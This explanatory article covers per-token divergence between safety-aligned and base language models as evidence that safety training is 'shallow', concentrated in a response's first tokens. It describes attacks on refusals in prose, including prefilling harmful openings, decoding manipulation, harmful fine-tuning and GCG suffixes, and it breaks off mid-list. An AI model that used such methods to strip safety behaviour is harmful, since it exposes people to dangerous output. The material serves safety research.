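# Per-token divergence from the base model as a measure of how deep safety alignment goes

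## What does a reader need to know about base models, safety training and attacks on it?

Per-token divergence measures how much safety training has changed a language model's predictions at each position in a response. Researchers give the same text to a model that refuses harmful requests and to the pretrained base model it was made from, then compare their predictions for each next word. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models and found most of the difference in the first few words of the answer. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment and argued that it helps explain why people can bypass such models' refusals so easily.

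### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end.

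Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response and $y_{<t}$ for all the response tokens before it. The probability that a model $\pi$ gives to a whole response of $n$ tokens is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times \pi(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with one term for each token position. We can therefore compare how much a model has changed at position 3 and at position 300. Per-token divergence measures the change at each position with the KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

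One tiny factor makes a whole product tiny. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, give the extreme case of a model that assigns probability zero to the first token of some harmful answer, but probability one to the rest once that token is in place. The harmful answer as a whole has probability zero, so the model looks perfectly safe, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest in full. Earlier tokens count the same in the formula whether somebody typed them or the model produced them.

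The software that runs the model picks each token from the distribution using settings that are separate from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. Top-k restricts the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

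### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. It continues whatever text it is given, so if that text is a question, even a harmful one, a likely continuation is an answer.

An aligned model is a base model that has been through instruction and safety training. "Alignment" here means that the model follows instructions but declines harmful ones, though the term has wider meanings elsewhere in AI safety. Developers usually align a model by combining supervised fine-tuning with a method that learns from preferences.

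In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good responses to a range of requests, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, summed over the tokens of each response. For safety, the training set includes harmful requests paired with refusals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to the same request and choosing the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Because RLHF trains the model only on responses it generates, a model that almost never begins a harmful answer gets almost no training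 on what to do after beginning one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same kind of comparison but needs neither a reward model nor freshly generated responses. For a request $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

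Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In safety data, the preferred response is typically the refusal.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned model that appears most often in this research, went through instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of RLHF that included safety data. Its refusals usually open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", called a refusal prefix. Qi and colleagues tested base and aligned models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, and the aligned version gave none. For Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% for the base model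 and 2.1% for the aligned one.

### Prefilling, decoding manipulation and harmful fine-tuning

Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of the model's response, so that the model has to continue from them. Attackers use it to skip the point where the model would have refused. Anyone who runs a model with open weights, meaning weights that its developer has published for download, can do this because they control the input text. Some companies' interfaces have also allowed it for legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, for example, explains how to use it to get output in a fixed format such as JSON. This option is becoming less available. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, return an error when a developer tries to prefill a response.

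Decoding manipulation changes the sampling settings without editing the request or the response. The attacker varies temperature, top-k and top-p and draws many responses until a harmful one appears. This attack, too, is available to anyone running open weights and to users of any interface that exposes the settings. Anthropic has blocked it on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which reject any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default.

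Harmful fine-tuning is further training on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. It uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but pushes the model in the opposite direction from safety training. Benign fine-tuning, on ordinary task data such as summaries or arithmetic, can also weaken safety behaviour unintentionally. Anyone with open weights can train the model as they like. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how customers can also fine-tune a model through a vendor's service. The customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains on it privately, and the customer can use the altered model but never sees its weights. OpenAI, whose service Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested, is now phasing out fine-tuning. A post on its developer forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that existing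 customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

Anyone who has a model's weights can carry out all of these attacks, and nobody can take that ability away after release. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards hold up when people modify a model.

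### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attacked model gives a response that a judge labels harmful. Researchers choose both the requests and the judge.

Much of this work takes its requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi and colleagues built it for their 2023 paper from the lists of prohibited uses in OpenAI's and Meta's policies. They took some instructions from published red-teaming data (records of people trying to draw harmful output from a model) and generated others with language models. The categories range from malware and child abuse to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. "Harmful" here means that a response breaks a company's usage policy, which is sometimes much milder than the word suggests. Qi and colleagues left out unlicensed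 legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, all of which OpenAI's policy restricted, because the models they tested mostly complied with such requests anyway. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *DataShield* (2026), a paper on spotting risky fine-tuning data, reports attack success rate on it.

The judge is usually another model, because there are too many responses to read by hand. In the 2023 paper it was GPT-4. Its prompt contained the usage policy, the request, the response and a set of scoring rules, and it returned a score from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything asked). Only a 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. Simpler methods missed many harmful responses. On the same outputs from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Qi and colleagues had fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3% and a search for refusal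 phrases flagged 77.0%, while the GPT-4 judge gave the top score to 88.8%. Moderation tools look mainly for toxic language, which a calm, polite answer to a dangerous question doesn't contain. The phrase search can mistake a fully compliant answer for a refusal if the answer adds that the activity is illegal.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, four of the authors scored 400 responses themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.79 when they used a threshold of 3 to label each response harmful or not harmful. That is good agreement, but the harmfulness rate uses a different cutoff.

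The measured ASR depends on the cutoff and the judging method. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judging methods from published papers to the same responses. The attack was GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request. On one judge's 1-to-5 scale, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Across the eight methods, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two methods disagreed about which of two Llama models was more vulnerable, though labels by one of the paper's authors showed hardly any difference between the models. All eight agreed that a second attack, which disables refusal by editing the model's internal activations, succeeded far more often than GCG, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 58 to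 91 percentage points.

A judge can also be fairer to one model than to another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success probability, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their worked example two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It makes different kinds of mistake on each, though, so the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. This deserves particular attention when the subject is deep alignment, because a response that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal is just the sort of text on which judges are likely to differ.

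An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many responses are drawn for each request. When Huang and colleagues introduced decoding manipulation in 2023, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. But they drew 392 responses to each request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the worst, while they drew only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

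ASRs from different studies are not always comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports ASR on HEx-PHI, but on a version with 300 instructions in 10 categories. It samples responses under 49 different settings, counts only the worst of them, and uses a different model as judge, so its rates are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Comparisons are worth trusting only within one study, between models tested with the same requests, number of tries and judge.

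Per-token divergence avoids much of this trouble because it needs only two models and a fixed text. Nobody has to run an attack or judge whether a response is harmful. It would be a convenient guide to a model's robustness if the place where an aligned model departs from its base model shows how easily someone can undo its safety.

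## How is per-token divergence measured, and what does it show?

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence turns the gap between the aligned and the base model's next-token distributions into a single number. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same vocabulary, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$. Per-token divergence has the aligned model's distribution in the place of $p$ and the base model's in the place of $q$. For a request $x$ and a response $y$, the divergence at token position $k$ is

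$$d_k(x,y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The divergence is an average over next tokens sampled from the aligned model. For each token, the quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the aligned model and its probability under the base model. A divergence of 0.7 nats therefore means that the tokens the aligned model picks are typically about twice as probable under that model as under the base model, and 2.3 nats means about ten times. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than Qi and Panda's, estimates this average by drawing 1,000 tokens from the trained model at each position instead of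 summing over the whole vocabulary.

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. With the aligned model first, each token is weighted by its probability under the aligned model, so the measure responds most strongly to tokens that alignment has made more likely. The usual RLHF penalty for straying from the starting model uses the same order, but its reference is the supervised fine-tuned model, whereas the reference for per-token divergence is the pretrained model. Per-token divergence therefore measures the combined effect of instruction training and safety training.

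Some researchers avoid choosing a direction by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) did in *Sparse but Critical*. This measure averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two distributions. It can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when software keeps only the most probable tokens from each model. The KL divergence can then be infinite, because the base model's list may lack a token that the aligned model favours.

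### From a harmful request to a curve

Measuring the divergence requires a response to run both models on. Qi and colleagues wanted to find out what safety training does once an answer is already harmful, so they didn't use Llama-2-7B-Chat's own responses to harmful requests, which would nearly always be refusals. Instead, they got a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had jailbroken for their 2023 work on fine-tuning. They call the resulting pairs of instructions and answers Harmful HEx-PHI. Because the answers come from a third model, the same texts can be used for both Llama and Gemma.

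At each position $k$ of a harmful answer, both models receive the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and $d_k$ is the divergence between their next-token distributions. The next token always comes from the fixed answer, whatever either model predicted, so neither model generates any text. The measurement takes little compute because a single pass over the whole text yields a model's distributions at every position.

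The last step is to average over examples. *SAVeR²*, a paper on safety training for reasoning models, writes out the average, and with the notation used here it is

$$\bar{d}(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} d_k(x,y)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of examples with a token at position $k$. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same direction of KL as Qi and colleagues. Plotting $\bar{d}(k)$ against $k$ gives the divergence curve. Answers differ in length, so the far end of a curve may rest on fewer examples than the start, and only on the longer ones.

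At position 1 the models condition only on the instruction, so the first point on the curve would be the same whether the answer that followed was harmful, harmless or a refusal. From position 2 onwards they also condition on the earlier tokens of the answer, so the curve depends on which answer is used. Along a harmful answer, a high value at position 20 means that the aligned model's prediction is still quite different from the base model's after 19 tokens of compliance, while a low value means that the two models predict much the same continuation. Qi and colleagues used the same answers for this curve and for their prefilling attack tests.

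### A worked example

Three kinds of next token are enough to show how per-token divergence behaves: one that signals refusal, one that signals compliance and one that signals neither. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, base model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | |
| Position 1, aligned model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.79 |
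| Position 20, base model | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.15 | |
| Position 20, aligned model | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

At position 1 the calculation is

$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.05} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.80} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.15} \approx 2.876 - 0.044 - 0.040 \approx 2.79$$

Almost all of the total comes from the refusal token. The probability of the compliance token falls from 0.80 to 0.01, but this contributes only −0.044 because the aligned model now almost never picks that token. With the base model first, the divergence would be 3.66, and most of it would come from the compliance token.

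The 0.97 is close to the rates found in real models. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of HEx-PHI instructions, and Gemma's instruction-tuned 7B model opens with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

At position 20, after 19 tokens of a harmful answer, the calculation is

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.82\ln\frac{0.82}{0.84} + 0.16\ln\frac{0.16}{0.15} \approx 0.0139 - 0.0198 + 0.0103 \approx 0.004$$

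The aligned model refuses 2% of the time here, compared with 1% for the base model, and it still complies 82% of the time. The divergence is about 600 times smaller than at the start. Jensen–Shannon divergence shows the same pattern on a compressed scale, falling from about 0.54 at position 1 to about 0.001 at position 20.

### The curves for chat models

Qi and colleagues measured per-token divergence for two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. They say safety training spends most of its KL "budget", a term from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, on the opening tokens.

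The metaphor is exact in only one case. If the response comes from the aligned model itself, the per-token values add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models over whole responses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{aligned}}}\Big[\sum_k d_k(x,y)\Big]$$

Per-token divergences measured along an answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo don't add up to the total divergence between the aligned and base models, because the aligned model would almost never write such text. The harmful-answer curve shows where the models' predictions differ once a response is already becoming harmful, not how training divided a fixed amount of change across tokens.

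How low must a curve fall, and how soon, before alignment counts as shallow? Qi and colleagues' definition of shallow alignment sets no threshold. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a formal version with two conditions. For any tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, however small, there must be positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

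$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}\big) < \varepsilon_1 \ \text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \big\|p_{\text{aligned}} - p_{\text{base}}\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for } t > t_2$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the alignment data. The first condition requires the aligned model to have learned the opening of those responses, which for a harmful request is a refusal. The second requires it to be practically the same as the base model later on. The definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it fits real models loosely. It doesn't limit $t_2$, so a model whose refusals held up for 500 tokens before fading would also count as shallow. The second condition also requires the difference to shrink to nothing, which measured curves don't have to do.

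*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on HEx-PHI requests, the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B starts at about 1.8 nats and falls to about 0.5, which is still well above zero. These values mean that the tokens the aligned model picks are about six times as probable under the aligned model as under the base model at the start, and about 1.6 times as probable later. Safety and instruction training therefore changed the model's predictions for later tokens too, though less than for the first ones.

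These values aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Bach and colleagues label the curve "normal decoding", which suggests that they computed it along text produced during generation, not along fixed harmful answers. A model partway through its own refusal is continuing very different text from a model partway through harmful instructions that someone else wrote.

The paper is also somewhat unclear about which models it compares. The curve is labelled Llama 3.1 8B, and the implementation notes pair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B. But the analysis of individual tokens lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. Meta built Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the earlier Llama 3 base, so comparing it with Llama-3.1-8B would mix the effects of alignment with other changes between the releases. The 1.8 and 0.5 probably come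 from the matched pair, since the decoding experiment that accompanies the curve also uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it would be safest to cite them as rough values.

The early peak also appears in models that have lost some of their safety. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares three models tuned for telecoms with their unaligned base models, on harmful requests about telecoms. All three diverge strongly over the first few tokens and then quickly converge on the base model. The paper treats this as token-level proof that telecom fine-tuning degrades safety. The curve alone is weak evidence for that claim, because Qi and colleagues found the same shape in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no harmful responses to plain HEx-PHI requests. Comparing each model with its version before telecom training would give better evidence of damage.

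### The same shape without refusals

The idea that alignment changes rather little predates these curves. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it only which format to use when talking to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, they assembled 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. Good performance after so little training is indirect evidence, because it doesn't show what the training changed inside the responses.

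Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an aligned model with its base model token by token, about half a year before Qi and colleagues posted their preprint. They gave the aligned model 1,000 varied instructions and recorded its answers under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and preceding text and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

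On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The comparison covered three pairs of models: Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2 and Vicuna (which was made by supervised fine-tuning alone), and Mistral and its instruction-tuned version. Fewer than 10% of positions were shifted in each pair.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and words from refusals and apologies, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The tokens that carried an answer's facts were usually unshifted. In one example about a dog breed, the base model could produce the answer fluently once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

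Lin and colleagues also found that KL divergence fell as responses went on. The average rank that the base model gave to the aligned model's token dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. The probability it gave to that token kept rising and came close to 1 near the end. Qi and colleagues later found a divergence curve of the same shape on harmful answers, but Lin and colleagues used general requests and took the aligned model's own answers as the reference text.

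Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found the pattern in training that had nothing to do with chat. They trained GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers, with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token. To see what the models had picked up, they had ChatGPT rewrite documents so that only one thing changed: the topic, the style or the facts. The same abstract might come back as a passage about finance, as a casual chat or with false claims in it. For each kind of change they measured how much more probable the model found one version than the other, which is a difference in average log-probability:

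$$\log\frac{p(\text{style } A)}{p(\text{style } B)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p(x_A^i) - \log p(x_B^i)\big]$$

Here $x_A^i$ and $x_B^i$ are two versions of the same document. This measure can be computed separately for each stretch of a text, though it isn't a KL divergence. The preference for biomedical topics and academic style was strongest in the first ten tokens, where the models acquired it from only 1,000 to 10,000 documents. It was much weaker from about the hundredth token, though it kept growing with more data. Factual learning was spread more evenly, since a fact can appear anywhere in a document.

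A model has the least context at the start of a text, so a general leaning towards a topic or tone can have the most effect there. Later tokens follow text that has already set the topic and tone. Zhang and Wu's result therefore suggests that almost any fine-tuning that changes style would produce some concentration of divergence at the start.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues also looked at preference training. They compared a model trained with DPO with the reference model it started from, and found that the two differed most in the early tokens of a response. Much of the information in the preference data seems to come early in the responses too. A reward model they trained on a large preference dataset scored 75.85% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, and 76.35% when they kept only the first 40% of each response. At 25%, accuracy fell to 69.92%, so the text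 after that point still mattered.

Training on mathematics gives a slightly different curve. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They measured divergence over the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, using 32 solutions per problem. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another.

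Average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle, and rose a little again at the end. The team links the early peak to choosing how to approach a problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual solutions varied widely around that average, with isolated spikes throughout. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced larger divergence across the whole response, but it was still highest at the start. How far divergence falls after the start seems to depend on the training method.

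The safety research also contains a hint of this. Bach and colleagues counted, at each position, the tokens that the base model favoured more strongly than the aligned model did. On harmful requests with a prefix meant to get around refusal, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from position 15 onwards. On ordinary instructions, it fell from 30 to 25. These counts are weak evidence because they come from the passage that names the mismatched Llama versions, but the decline on harmless requests fits the other results.

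Qi and colleagues acknowledge Lin's and Zhang and Wu's findings, and present their own as concrete support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis remains in dispute. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few weights must change, or how much prompting alone can do. It adds that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, which has left the hypothesis open to criticism, and it proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory. A divergence curve doesn't settle the dispute, because two models can agree on nearly every token and still differ on the few that determine what the response is about.

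A tall early peak in divergence on harmful requests isn't specific to refusal training, because an aligned model also learns to open its replies like an assistant. Comparing it with the pretrained base model measures both changes together. Replacing the base model in the formula with a model that has had instruction training but no safety training could separate them.

The low stretch of the curve after the peak is more informative than the peak itself, but its meaning depends on the reference text. When the text answers an ordinary question, staying close to the base model late in the answer is harmless and even useful, because the model is drawing on what it learned in pretraining. When the text is a harmful answer, low divergence means that the aligned model, once past the opening, is likely to continue as the base model would.

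## Why does safety training change mainly the first tokens?

Qi and colleagues showed that a base model needs very little help to refuse. They used prefilling to make the model safer rather than to attack it. For each HEx-PHI prompt, they started the response with one of five stock refusal phrases, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from the two base models.

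| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When forced to open with the best phrase, the base Gemma model gave fewer harmful responses than the aligned Gemma model did with no forced opening (2.1%). The aligned models gave no harmful responses with any of the phrases. The phrases that worked best were the clearest refusals. "I apologize" can begin many kinds of response, but it is hard to continue "I apologize, but I cannot" with a set of instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary text in pretraining, since people who start by declining a request don't usually go on to fulfil it.

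Some base models also refuse without a forced opening. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Some of the pretrained models' refusals may come from chatbot answers in their training data. The post reports different results for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. But a comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, trained on an older public text collection called the Pile, still refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent.

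### The shortcut

If the base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, safety training only needs to make the first tokens of a refusal likely, without teaching the model to prefer refusal at every position in the response. Qi and colleagues call this a safety shortcut.

A rough calculation shows how far the shortcut could go on its own. Suppose training changed only the opening, so that the model began with a refusal 96.1% of the time, as Llama-2-7B-Chat does, and otherwise behaved like its base model. If every refusal opened with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses would be

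$$0.961 \times 2.1\% + 0.039 \times 68.6\% \approx 4.7\%$$

If every refusal opened with only "I cannot", the harmful-response rate would be about 18%, but the real chat model's rate is zero. The opening alone could therefore account for most of the fall from 68.6%, but training must also have changed something after the first two words. The forced openings also show this, since the base Llama model still gave harmful responses 16.4% of the time after "I cannot" and the aligned model never did.

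Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what happens when a model learns from stock refusals alone. They trained the base versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They used three versions of the data, in which the response to each harmful request was only a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", only an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or the statement followed by the explanation.

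The stock statement was enough for plain harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench. Llama complied with 3% of them after training on statements alone and 2% after training on full refusals. The gap was wider on four benchmarks of jailbreak-style requests, where Llama's average compliance was 25% with statements alone and 21% with full refusals, and Mistral's was 27% and 16%. The explanations in the full refusals evidently taught the models something that the stock statements didn't.

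Models trained on explanations alone were about as safe as those trained on full refusals (20% for Llama and 15% for Mistral on the same benchmarks), so a stock refusal phrase isn't necessary. Llama also answered more harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark after training on explanations alone (71%) than after training on full refusals (39%). The model trained on full refusals even declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim conclude that stock phrases teach models to react to alarming words instead of to what the person is asking. They didn't measure divergence from the base model, so it's unclear how far into a response the effect of the explanations extends. An explanation that opens by stating that the act is illegal may also work mainly through its first few words.

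### What training never shows the model

Qi and colleagues think safety training takes the shortcut of changing mainly the first tokens because nothing in the usual process encourages deeper changes. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, people don't naturally write responses that explain half of a burglary and then refuse to continue. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes the same gap as a "refusal position bias", in which words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" always come within the first few tokens of a safe response, so models don't learn to produce them later.

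RLHF leaves the same gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the mathematics of this. Let $H$ be the harmfulness of a complete response, between 0 and 1, and let $h_t$ be the harm to expect after the first $t$ tokens if the model writes the rest itself. Each new token moves this expectation up or down by $h_t - h_{t-1}$, and $H$ is the initial expectation plus all of these moves. RLHF reduces the average harm by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ alters the average fastest. A move at one position is zero on average given the tokens before it, so the cross-terms between different positions cancel. Only one term per position remains:

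$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is zero if every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, so a position contributes to training only if the choice of token there still affects how harmful the response will be. If the first $k$ tokens fully determine the harm, later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the point where the harm is determined the harm horizon.

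The refusal-prefix experiment gives some idea of how early in a response its harmfulness is determined. If we treat harm as a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)$. For the base Llama model, this is 0.22 with no prefix, 0.14 after "I cannot" and 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot". The tokens after this five-word refusal therefore make little difference to whether the response is harmful.

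Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF follows from the same formula. The outer average runs over text the model itself writes, so a harmful opening that the model almost never produces gets almost no weight, even though a refusal after that opening would matter a great deal.

Young's conclusion that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is stronger than the mathematics supports for real models. The gradient vanishes completely only if the opening fully determines the harm, and real openings don't. Lyu and colleagues could turn responses harmful by inserting a harmful passage deep inside a refusal. Young's analysis is also purely theoretical and assumes a fixed and known measure of harm.

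Divergence can be nonzero at late positions even when the gradient there is zero. All positions share the same weights, so training that changes the opening also shifts later predictions. Young shows that, past the harm horizon, these shifts are unrelated to harm. They may be one reason why the divergence that Bach and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B levelled off at about 0.5 nats instead of zero. Another likely reason is instruction training, which affects style throughout a response.

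### Why later tokens might teach little

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need a separate explanation because they train on fixed responses. Qi and colleagues' argument about missing examples is harder to apply to DPO, because its rejected responses are often complete harmful answers. The model sees harmful tokens late in these responses, and the loss lowers their probability. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both methods.

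Training does little where the model already predicts the right token. The supervised loss at a position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training example. The model computes $p$ by applying the softmax function to its logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size $1-p$. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95. If it gives a later token a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size only 0.01.

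Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property if, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the alignment data.

When one token has nearly all the probability, the softmax function is almost flat, so small changes to the logits barely affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared size of its derivative is below $2\varepsilon$. If the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights has size at most $C$, then the derivative of the late predictions with respect to the weights has size below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The late tokens therefore add little to the training gradient, and the first update barely changes the late predictions.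 The model is still nearly as consistent as before, with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, so the same reasoning applies to each later update.

Their theorem covers a fixed number of training steps with either loss. It requires:

- near-certain continuation by the base model after position $t_c$;
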